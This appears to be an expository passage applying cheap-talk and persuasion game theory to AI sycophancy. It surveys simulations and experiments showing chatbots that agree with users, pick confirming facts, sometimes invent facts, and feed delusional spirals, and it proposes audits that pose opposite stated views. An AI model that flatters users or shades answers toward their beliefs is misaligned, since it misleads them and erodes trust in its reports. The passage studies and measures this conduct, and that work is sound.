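| 0.05 | 7 | 0.0028 | 0.014 | 6 | 0.0047 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.0055 | 0.029 | 4 | 0.0094 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.0112 | 0.058 | 3 | 0.0181 |
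| 0.4 | 3 | 0.0208 | 0.115 | 2 | 0.0342 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.0208 | 0.173 | 2 | 0.0508 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.0208 | 0.260 | 1 | 0.0833 |

The receiver always does best in the equilibrium with the most intervals when the sender's bias is constant, but not always when the bias is toward her belief. At w = 0.2 she prefers three intervals to four, and at w = 0.4 she prefers two to three. Kawamura works through the case w = 0.45, where the three intervals have lengths of 1/12, 10/12 and 1/12. The sender gives the middle answer, which amounts to "I'm not sure", five times out of six, and the receiver's mean loss is 0.0483. The loss falls to 0.0208 if they use only two messages, so she would do better to insist on a yes or no answer.

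The discussion-paper version of Kawamura's article also reports that the sender would prefer three messages in this example. That seems to be an arithmetical slip, because his own payoff formula gives the sender a loss of 0.0798 with three messages and 0.0771 with two. If V is the receiver's mean loss, the mean loss of a sycophantic sender is

(1 − 2w)V + w²/12

Both parties therefore rank equilibria in the same order as long as w is below 1/2.

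### The shape of a small bias

*Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) approximates the most informative equilibrium for small biases of any shape. If all states are equally likely, the squared length of the interval around a state increases with the state at a rate of eight times the bias there. The intervals therefore get wider as the state rises if the bias is upward, and narrower if it is downward.

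For a sycophantic sender, Dilmé's formula gives an interval around ω whose squared length is about 4wω(1 − ω). At ω = 1/2 the length is √w, which for w = 0.1 matches the exact answer to three decimal places. The receiver's mean loss is w/18, found by dividing the squared length by 12 and averaging over all states.

The receiver's loss would be about 1.7 times as large with the matching constant bias as with a sycophant. With a contrarian sender, whose bias is w(ω − 1/2), it would be w/36, half her loss with a sycophant. A contrarian's intervals are narrowest around the belief, where the two parties agree, and he can use any number of them, while a sycophant can use only finitely many. Dilmé credits Alonso and Matouschek (2008) with showing that infinitely many messages are possible with some linear biases of this kind, and Gordon (2010) with extending the result to outward biases in general.

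According to Wolitzky, the main lesson of the Crawford–Sobel model is that closer preferences leave more room for informative talk. Dilmé shows that with an inward bias this can fail if preferences become closer in only some states. His example is a central banker who wants investors to respond less to short-term news than they would like. If a successor wants just as much restraint from investors in low states but less in high ones, communication about the high states gets worse.

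The same could happen with a partly corrected sycophant. Suppose a developer halves the pull only in states where the truth is higher than the user believes. By Dilmé's approximation, the user's mean loss rises from w/18 to w/16. The sender's bias in the lower states still makes him vague around her belief. In the upper states, his downward bias makes the intervals narrower again, so when that bias is weaker, they stay wide farther above her belief. Halving the pull in every state would instead halve the loss.

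### Saying which side the truth is on

For every w below 1, there is an equilibrium in which the sender tells the receiver whether the truth is above or below her belief. His preferred action is always on the same side of the belief as the truth, so he never gains by naming the wrong side. The receiver chooses 1/4 or 3/4, and her mean loss falls from 1/12 to 1/48. By contrast, a sender with a constant bias of 1/4 or more cannot convey any information.

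This equilibrium is less secure than it looks because, when w is above 1/2, the term (1 − 2w)V is negative and the sender is better off when the receiver knows less. At w = 0.6, his mean loss is 0.026 if he names the side and 0.013 if she ignores him. In *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, Melumad and Shibano (1991) found the same conflict in a model of organisations, where, with enough disagreement, communication helps the person who decides but harms the one who informs her. Kawamura suggests that this may help explain why underconfident people avoid speaking up.

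Gordon also tests whether the two parties return to an equilibrium when they start close to it and each repeatedly responds to what the other did last. If the bias is inward and symmetric around the middle of the scale, they return only to the equilibrium with one interval fewer than the maximum.

For w = 0.1, that leaves four intervals instead of five and raises the receiver's mean loss only from 0.0055 to 0.0062. Even the five-interval equilibrium is only slightly fragile, since errors grow by about 0.5% a round. But when w is above 1/2, equilibria have at most two intervals, so only the one without communication passes the test. At w = 0.6, if the parties first split the scale at 0.51 instead of 0.5, the split moves 25% further from the middle each round and runs off the scale after 18 rounds. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) find in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* that,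 with an upward bias, such adjustment leads to the equilibrium with the most intervals, provided that higher messages always go with higher states and actions and that a standard regularity condition holds.

The message about sides also depends on the sender being pulled toward the middle of what the receiver thinks possible. Suppose a user says she believes 0.8 but privately considers every value equally likely, and the sender is pulled toward 0.8. His bias is then

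w(0.8 − ω) = w(0.5 − ω) + 0.3w

The last term is a constant bias, equal to 0.12 at w = 0.4. Either part of the bias alone would allow at least two intervals, but together they allow only one. With a split at any point y, the sender at the boundary wants the action 0.6y + 0.32, which is always above the halfway point between the two available actions, 0.5y + 0.25. He therefore always chooses the higher message. Because the user overstated her view, the sender cannot tell her anything credible.

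### A sender who cares about the message

So far the sender has cared only about what the receiver does. A reward model, however, scores the reply and not the user's later action. Suppose therefore that the sender wants a report m that is close to the truth but also close to the receiver's belief, and has the loss

(1 − w)(m − ω)² + w(m − μ)²

The best report is (1 − w)ω + wμ. This is the same formula as before, and it also describes the slanted newspaper in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. But here it gives what the sender says instead of what he wants her to do, and he has no reason to respond if she corrects for the slant. A receiver who knows w and μ can recover the truth exactly:

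ω = (m − wμ) / (1 − w)

If a user believes 0.8 and knows that the sender gives that belief weight w = 0.4, she can recover the truth from a report of 0.62 by calculating (0.62 − 0.32)/0.6 = 0.5. Even with w = 0.9, this sender reveals the truth exactly, whereas the sender in the cheap-talk game can at best reveal whether the truth is above or below her belief.

A sender who cares about the action would send the same reports to users who take every number literally, because their action matches the report. Those users would be misled. If they started to correct for the slant, he would slant his reports further, and both would be back in the cheap-talk game.

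*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies senders between these two extremes. The sender cares about the receiver's action but also bears a cost for misreporting that grows with the size of the lie. This cost might come from random audits, the effort of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. When the cost is zero, the model is the Crawford–Sobel game, and as the cost becomes very large, reports approach the truth.

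Kartik's sender always wants the receiver to think the state is higher than it is. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, the sender inflates almost every report, and the receiver expects this and adjusts for it. She recovers the exact truth in low states but not in the highest ones, where the scale leaves no room for further inflation and different states have to share messages. Full revelation is therefore impossible, however high the cost of lying. On a scale without a top, even a tiny cost of lying makes full revelation possible, a result Kartik attributes to work by himself and others.

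A pull toward the receiver's belief moves reports away from the ends of the scale, so the difficulty arises elsewhere. Suppose the sender's loss is the squared gap between the receiver's action and the action the sender wants, plus k(m − ω)², where m is the report and ω is the truth. Ignoring the ends of the scale, we can look for an equilibrium in which each report lies a fraction c of the way from the belief to the truth and the receiver exactly reverses this shift.

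In a state at a distance d above the belief, the receiver's action is then too high for the sender by wd. If he raises his report by a small amount δ, she raises her action by δ/c, which costs him 2wdδ/c. The higher report is also closer to the truth, which saves him 2k(1 − c)dδ. The two effects balance when

c(1 − c) = w/k

The left side is never more than 1/4, so such an equilibrium exists only if k is at least 4w. For w = 0.1 and k = 1, c is about 0.89, and the receiver can recover the truth from reports that are 11% too close to her belief. With the same w but k below 0.4, reports no longer fully reveal the truth when it is near her belief. A moderate cost of lying can therefore allow full revelation when the bias is toward the receiver's belief, even though no cost is high enough to allow it when the bias is upward and the scale has a top.

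Even when the sender cares only about the message, the receiver can fail to undo the pull because she does not know how strong it is. A receiver who believes 0.8 and hears 0.62 will conclude that the truth is 0.575 if she thinks w is 0.2, 0.35 if she thinks it is 0.6, and 0.62 if she suspects no pull. If the sender has only a noisy hint of what she believes, she has the same problem as the manager in the yes-man example.

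Rounding also causes larger errors as the pull w grows, because the receiver divides any error in the report by 1 − w. If the sender rounds to the nearest tenth, the report can be off by up to 0.05. After correction, the error can be as large as 0.083 when w = 0.4 and 0.5 when w = 0.9.

The extreme case is a question with only two answers. Suppose a user is 90% sure of a claim, and the sender must call it true or false. With w = 0.6, the sender would like to report 0.94 if the claim is true and 0.54 if it is false. Both numbers are closer to "true" than to "false", so the sender says "true" either way, and the user cannot work out which case holds by correcting for the bias.

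### Comparing answers across users

A sender biased toward the receiver's belief gives different answers to the same question when users believe different things. Suppose the truth is 0.5 and the sender puts a weight w of 0.4 on the user's belief. A user who believes 0.2 gets the report 0.38 and a user who believes 0.8 gets 0.62, so the two reports average to the truth even though each is off by 0.12.

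An auditor who checks only whether the adviser's errors average out to zero will find nothing wrong. The same auditor would catch a sender with a constant bias of 0.12, who would tell both users 0.62. In general, the average error across users is

w × (average belief − truth)

Such an audit therefore detects the pull only when users tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the two users believed 0.6 and 0.8, the reports would be 0.54 and 0.62, and the average error would be 0.08. In the first example, averaging the squared errors would reveal a problem but would not distinguish the sycophantic sender from the constantly biased one, since both would score 0.0144. Asking every question neutrally would miss the pull, since the assistant in the savings example gives the correct figure to anyone who states no view.

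The auditor can find the pull by asking the same question twice, with opposite stated views. The difference between the two reports, divided by the difference between the two beliefs, is

(0.62 − 0.38) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4

which is w. The auditor doesn't need to know the truth, because it cancels out when one report is subtracted from the other. A constant bias cancels as well, so on this measure the broker would score zero.

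An auditor who knows the truth can also calculate any constant bias from the same two reports. Suppose the reports were 0.48 and 0.72. The pull is still 0.4, which on its own would give an average report of 0.5. The actual average is 0.6, so the sender also has a constant bias of 0.1. Fein and colleagues used a simple version of this comparison when they recorded how often reward models sided with right and wrong suggestions from the user.

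Two stated views give only one estimate of w. A real assistant might go along with a slightly mistaken user but correct an absurd claim. If so, the pull toward the user's view would weaken as the user's error grew. An auditor could check this by adding views at different distances from the truth.

On an uncertain question, the user's opinion may be evidence, and if so, an honest adviser should move partway toward it. A difference between the two answers is therefore not always sycophancy. This problem does not arise with the savings question, because arithmetic determines its answer.

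## What a user can learn from an adviser who tends to agree

A user, unlike an auditor, usually states one view, gets one reply and has to decide how much it should change her mind. If she knows the adviser's bias, she can correct a numerical reply for it, but with a yes or no she can only work out how much information the reply still carries.

### One reply to a question with two answers

Suppose either A or B is true, and a user tells her adviser that she is 70% sure of A. The adviser investigates and finds the right answer 90% of the time, but in half of his replies he ignores what he found and repeats her view. His sycophancy rate s, the probability that he chooses a reply to agree rather than to inform, is 0.5.

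If A is true, he says A in every echoed reply and in 90% of the others:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

If B is true, he still says A in every echoed reply, and in 10% of the others by mistake:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

By Bayes's rule, his agreement should raise her confidence in A to

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.55) = 0.665 / 0.83 ≈ 80%

If she thinks he is impartial, she uses 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.95 and 0.55, and her confidence rises to 0.63/0.66, or about 95%.

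Disagreement keeps its full force. He says B only when he is not echoing her, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if B is true and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if A is true. The probability of B is then

(0.3 × 0.45) / (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.135 / 0.17 ≈ 79%

An impartial adviser would say B twice as often in both cases, so the factor of two cancels and the answer is again 79%. When a yes-man contradicts her, she should believe him as readily as she would believe an honest adviser with the same knowledge.

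The table repeats the calculation for other sycophancy rates. Its last column gives the share of questions she gets right if she follows his advice.

| Sycophancy rate s | He agrees | Her confidence in A after agreement | Her confidence in B after disagreement | Her choice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 95% | 79% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 87% | 79% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 80% | 79% | 80% |
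| 0.75 | 92% | 75% | 79% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | never happens | 70% |

A user who wrongly thinks the adviser is impartial makes the same choices as one who knows he is biased, since both pick A when he agrees and B when he doesn't. But her confidence is wrong. With s = 0.5, he agrees on 83 questions out of 100. She expects to be mistaken on about 4 of those and is mistaken on 16 or 17. Her overconfidence becomes harmful when she has a drastic option, such as moving all her savings, that she would take only if she felt almost certain.

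The user cannot tell from the rate of agreement alone whether the adviser is echoing her views or she is better informed than she thought. If her views are right 70% of the time, an impartial adviser would agree with 66% of them, and this one agrees with 83%. But an impartial adviser would also agree with 83% of her views if she were right 91% of the time.

### A hundred rounds of conversation

Over a longer conversation the error can compound, because each reply affects the view she states next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model this process in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They want to explain why some people leave long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish things, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project had recorded almost 300 such cases.

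The model has a question with two answers, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states a view, choosing each answer with the probability she currently gives it. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time and otherwise voices the opposite worry.
2. The bot draws two facts that bear on the question, comparable to the day's headlines. Each fact favours the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
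3. With probability 1 − s, the bot reports one of the two facts at random. With probability s, it reports whatever most strengthens the view she has just stated. One version of the bot can invent a fact for this purpose, while the other has to pick from the two real ones.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes's rule, and the next round begins.

She starts at 50%. For each value of s from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point.

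A naive user, who assumes that s is 0, multiplies her odds on an answer by 3/2 for every fact she hears in its favor. She needs 12 more facts for the false answer than against it to become 99% sure of it, since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial bot, the chance of reaching such a surplus is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends.

The table shows what Chandra and colleagues found about sycophantic bots. An informed user knows how the bot works but not its value of s. She starts by treating every value as equally likely, then learns about s and the question together.

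| User | Sycophantic replies | How often she becomes sure of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | May be invented | Rises with s, reaching 50% at s = 1 |
| Naive | Always true | Less often, but still rises with s and exceeds the impartial rate from s = 0.1 |
| Informed | May be invented | Much less often; exceeds the impartial rate for s from 0.1 to 0.5, then declines |
| Informed | Always true | Less often than a naive user; rises with s and exceeds the impartial rate from s = 0.2 |

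The figure in the first row is 50% because a bot with s = 1 gives no information about the truth, and the user becomes convinced of whichever view she happened to state first. A bot that invented claims at random, ignoring her opinion, also misled naive users, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every value of s above 0, so false claims alone don't account for the spirals.

### Why true facts can still mislead

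If the naive user states the false view, an impartial bot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A truthful sycophantic bot does so whenever at least one of the two facts supports it, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If she states the true view, her chance of hearing a fact that supports it is 60% with the impartial bot and 1 − 0.4² = 84% with the sycophantic one.

An undecided user states each view half the time, so even if every reply is sycophantic, she hears support for the false answer with probability (0.64 + 0.16)/2 = 40%, the same as from an impartial bot. The selection adds weight to whichever answer she is leaning toward, and a few chance facts early on can determine which way she leans.

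Once the user has settled on the false view and keeps stating it, a truthful bot supports that view with probability 0.4 + 0.24s. This exceeds one half if s is above about 0.42, and the evidence she hears then tends to push her further from the truth. If the bot can invent facts, the probability is 0.4 + 0.6s, which exceeds one half if s is above 1/6. Truthfulness helps, but it helps less when the bot has more facts to choose from. With ten facts instead of two, a truthful bot could find a true one that favours the false view 99.4% of the time.

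Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate s for leading models at 50–70%, based on the 2025 benchmark of medical and mathematical queries. But models gave up correct answers far less often than that, so the relevant rate could be above or below these thresholds.

A user who knows that her adviser tends to agree can adjust for it. If she knew that a truthful bot had s = 1, a fact in favour of her stated view would multiply her odds by 0.84/0.64, or 1.3, instead of 1.5. A contrary fact would lower her odds more than usual, dividing them by 0.36/0.16, or 2.25, because it would mean that the bot had found no fact in favour of her view.

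But she has to infer s from the conversation, and a truthful bot makes this harder. A bot that invents facts never contradicts her in a sycophantic reply, so a high s soon becomes obvious. When she is wrong, a truthful bot contradicts her in 36% of its sycophantic replies because it has no fact that supports her, and this makes it look impartial. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is why truthful bots misled informed users more often than bots that invented facts. In two real cases, chat transcripts show that people kept spiralling even after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy.

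Even so, the danger to informed users is necessarily small in this model. When a user who understands the bot and reasons correctly is 99% sure of an answer, she must be right at least 99% of the time, averaged over the values of s she considers possible. Both answers are equally likely at the start, so she can become that sure of the false one in at most about 1% of conversations, though this limit does not apply to naive users. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase would affect a great many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

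### The comparison with Bayesian persuasion

Chandra and colleagues liken the informed user to the judge in an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). The judge wants to reach the right verdict and initially puts the probability that the defendant is guilty at 30%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses what kind of investigation to run and must by law report the full result. The judge knows which investigation he chose.

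The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants. An incriminated defendant is guilty with probability 0.3/0.6 = 50%, just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

The example shows that a person can understand a source's strategy perfectly and still act as the source wants more often than she would with full information. But the source doesn't shift her beliefs in its favour on average. The judge's belief in guilt is 50% in six cases out of ten and 0% in the other four, which averages to the original 30%. She is also no worse off than with no investigation, because she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, as she would by acquitting everybody.

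An informed user is in the same position. By her own estimate, she will do at least as well on average by listening to a sycophantic bot as by listening to nobody, though she would learn more from an impartial one.

Unlike the prosecutor, who wants one particular verdict, the bot also has no preferred answer. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal a result once he has it, but the bot conceals one fact in every round and in one version makes facts up. Kamenica (2019) notes that persuasion models give the sender more power to commit to a strategy than cheap talk models do.

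### Examples that fit the user's guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Their chatbot produces the kind of evidence that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, rather than searching for the most flattering fact.

Consider again a user who is 70% sure of A, with facts that favour A 60% of the time if A is true and 40% of the time if B is true. She states A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the chatbot replies with a fact typical of the view she stated. The chance that this fact favours A is

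0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

A fact favouring A raises her confidence in A to 0.42/0.54, or 78%, and one favouring B lowers it to 0.28/0.46, or 61%. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is still exactly 70%. If A is true, an honest source would raise the average to 71%, and many such replies would lead nearly everyone to believe the truth.

Over a long conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, each user becomes nearly certain of one answer or the other, although the average belief across users stays the same. Even if A is false, 70% of these users end up nearly certain of it. Nothing in the conversation would alert them, because 54% of the facts they see favour A, the same share they would expect from an honest source.

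Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. The researchers gave the model different instructions for each of five groups.

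| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the task with no special instruction | 5.9% |

Participants who used the uninstructed model found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, but their confidence in their guess rose by 5.4 points out of 100. This was close to the 9.5-point rise in the group whose sequences always fitted their guess. Confidence fell by 20.6 points in the group whose guesses the chatbot contradicted and by 56.8 points in the random group.

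As in the model with truthful bots, confirming sequences such as 8, 10, 12 did fit the real rule. They misled people because none of them ruled out the narrower guess. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since participants with the flattering chatbot found the rule at least as often as those with the uninstructed one.

Some of the comparisons are less secure. The difference in how often the confirming and contradicting groups found the rule could be due to chance. In the random group, 16.1% of participants left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. It is also unclear why the uninstructed model behaved as it did. Batista and Griffiths suggest that preference training may have taught it to confirm guesses, or that it may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples.

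### Choices that moved closer together

In a much broader experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a sycophantic assistant made people's decisions less extreme, contrary to what the results above might suggest. About 1,500 American adults each completed ten tasks from a set of 30 that other researchers had assembled. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments, estimating a tax bill and judging a public policy.

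In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending the stranger a substantial amount or only a little. They then decided alone, after talking with a baseline chatbot for about three minutes, or after talking with the same chatbot when it was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The baseline chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on the participant's side. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. Among participants who decided alone, the average choices of the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

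The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. It grew by a marginally significant amount in only one, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee. The overall figure depends somewhat on three tasks with only two options, where a person who already leans one way has little room to move further. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' confidence instead of their choices for those three, the reduction was 0.13 standard deviations.

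Smaller gaps are not always better, since two people may rightly want to give different amounts to a stranger. But in tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so random confusion is unlikely to explain the smaller gaps.

The more sycophantic version, with 77% of its considerations on the participant's side, removed most of the effect. The gap shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sycophancy therefore did move participants apart, as the theory predicts, but something else in the conversation brought them closer together by at least as much.

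Conlon and Schwardmann think that information explains this. People are more likely to have overlooked the reasons against their leaning, so the few that a chatbot mentions may influence them more. As an illustration, suppose a participant already knows three quarters of the reasons on her side and one quarter of those on the other. Of ten considerations from the baseline chatbot, 6.2 support her leaning and 3.8 oppose it, but only about 1.6 of the supporting ones are new to her, compared with about 2.9 of the opposing ones. The more sycophantic version gives her about 1.9 new supporting reasons and 1.7 new opposing ones, which nearly cancel.

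Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most (85%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82% also expected it to push choices apart. Only six correctly predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy would work against this.

### How much agreement users want

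The finding would matter less if other assistants were, or soon became, more sycophantic than the one in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but about 65% were less one-sided than the baseline chatbot, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. One-sidedness showed no clear trend among models released since 2024.

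Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but they give a developer no reason to add sycophancy.

Instructions may reduce an adviser's tendency to agree. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instruction, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and an "objective" one was told to put accuracy first while remaining respectful. On separate test questions where a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version's final answers were correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the uninstructed version and 9% for the most agreeable one.

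Participants rated the objective version about 0.8 points lower for respect than the uninstructed one and 0.6 points lower for satisfaction, on five-point scales. They rated the two agreeable versions about the same as the uninstructed one. The two experiments suggest that ordinary assistants are already about as agreeable as users want, so a developer loses approval by reducing agreement and gains none by increasing it. However, Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a cooler tone, so a warmer objective version might have been just as accurate without losing approval.

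Demand may also depend on the subject. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants discussed personal dilemmas, and a majority chose a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt well understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from their different comparison groups. Chandra and colleagues compared sycophantic bots with an impartial one, Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with random evidence, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no conversation at all. In the two-answer example, the user is right on 80% of questions with an adviser who echoes half the time, 90% with an impartial adviser and 70% alone. The echoing adviser is therefore harmful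 compared with an impartial one but helpful compared with none. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, so their experiments don't show whether people would have judged their own conflicts better with no AI.

The amount of information in the replies also affects how much users disagree after asking. Suppose two users give A probabilities of 70% and 30%, and each asks the adviser from the two-answer example, who echoes half the time. If they know this, the 40-point gap between them shrinks to about 30 points on average, whichever answer is true. If they think he is impartial, it widens to about 53 points. With an adviser who really is impartial, it shrinks to 16. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves a general result of this kind: when two people have different priors, each expects more informative evidence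 to bring the other's belief, on average, closer to her own prior.

Even when users think the adviser is impartial, their views move closer together if he echoes them in less than about 32% of his replies. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants may therefore have discounted what the chatbot told them, or its sycophancy may have been mild enough that they didn't need to. Participants who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI responded much like the rest, which gives some support to the second explanation.

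Misplaced trust in the adviser can also change a user's confidence without changing her choice, as in the two-answer example. Conlon and Schwardmann found a hint of the same pattern. Compared with the baseline chatbot, the more sycophantic version made participants more certain of their decisions but reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

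Naveed and Fain likewise found no difference between their four versions of the chatbot in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the uninstructed one. That comparison is less certain than it looks, because the overall test for differences in how often confidence fell narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

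Finally, the conversations differed greatly in length. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants exchanged about nine messages with the chatbot on each task before moving on to a new one. Naveed and Fain's discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, five replies can raise a naive user's confidence from 50% to at most 88%, and reaching 99% takes at least 12. So even if the simulation were completely accurate, experiments this short would not produce a spiral.

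Conversations in real delusional spirals differ from those in the experiments. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chats in which users had developed delusions, and found that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and sometimes dismissed contrary evidence. Because these chats all went badly, they don't show how often long conversations go badly. Nor can they show by themselves whether the chatbot led the user or followed her. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) proposes a statistical model that could help distinguish leading from following. It estimates how strongly each side's earlier messages raise the odds that the other will endorse a delusion, and over how many turns that influence fades.

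## Where trained language models differ from the sender in the model

The sender in an advice game knows the state ω, wants the receiver to take a particular action, chooses messages with the receiver's reaction in mind, and has a single bias. A trained language model may depart from each of these assumptions. Some departures have little effect on what a user can learn from the model, while others limit how well a measured bias predicts the model's next reply.

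### No payoff after training

In the Crawford–Sobel game, the sender's payoff depends on what the receiver does. A trained language model receives no reward when a user acts, for example when a saver leaves her money in a fund. A reward model scored its replies during training, and the developer then fixed its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). Even during training, the score depended on the reply and not on what anyone did next.

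Economists usually answer this kind of objection by saying that a preference in their models only has to summarise behaviour, so it is enough if the adviser acts as if it had the bias. The theory of preference training partly supports this. A fully trained model gives replies the same probabilities as an adviser who wanted a high reward but was penalised for departing from its earlier behaviour. On prompts like those in training, the model should therefore act as if it wanted the reward.

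But once the user corrects for the pull, an adviser that acts as if it wants an agreeable message behaves differently from one that acts as if it wants an agreeable action. In the earlier example, where she believes 0.8, the truth is 0.5 and w is 0.4, the first adviser keeps reporting 0.62. The second acts as if it wants her to end up at 0.62, so it raises its report to 0.692, which she corrects to (0.692 − 0.32)/0.6 = 0.62.

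Researchers could run this test on an assistant by stating in the prompt that the user discounts agreement. If the assistant's replies stayed the same, a simple rule for shading reports would predict them just as well as a cheap-talk game would, and users could correct for the shading without causing more of it.

### Language models in the sender's role

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each prompt gave a model the state ω, the bias b and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message. Some prompts urged the model to maximise its own payoff, some stressed honesty and some did neither.

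The planned experiment used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. The eight models received 39,569 calls in total. A statistical program called a decoder played the receiver instead of a person. It learned from a model's other messages which states usually went with which message, and estimated the state from that.

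The table compares the information in the messages with the most informative equilibrium, on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full revelation). The averages leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias b | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 | 2.8 |
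| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 | 4.5 |

The models mostly announced the state plus their bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. A receiver who knows b can subtract it and recover the state, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. The pattern was less exact at larger biases, but even at b = 0.12, the models' typical losses imply a mean loss for the receiver of about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in equilibrium.

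A strategic sender would respond to the subtraction by exaggerating more. The models did not, and it made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty. Misunderstanding the game is unlikely to explain this in the reasoning models. When asked separately which action each party would want, they got both right in 41 of 45 cases. The other models did so in 39 of 60.

### What hints about the partition revealed

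In further prompts, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models that the equilibrium divides the states into intervals and gave the number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 did so in 20–64%. The four models without reasoning almost never did.

The researchers nearly missed this result because of their decoder. It took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line from those numbers to the states. That worked when messages were bare numbers such as 0.62. But with the hint, one message might contain "Interval 7" and another the endpoints 0.51 and 0.74, and the decoder treated these as 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At b = 0.01, 80% of GPT-5.5's messages contained the exact boundaries, but the decoder scored it as a sender with only two intervals and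 an information value of 0.170.

When the researchers then fitted a separate rule for each type of message, the same messages gave six intervals and a value of 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529. The percentages above come from another check, in which the researchers compared the wording of every message directly with the correct boundaries, without any decoder. In ordinary advice, too, a reader who misunderstands an adviser's way of speaking can learn almost nothing from very informative messages.

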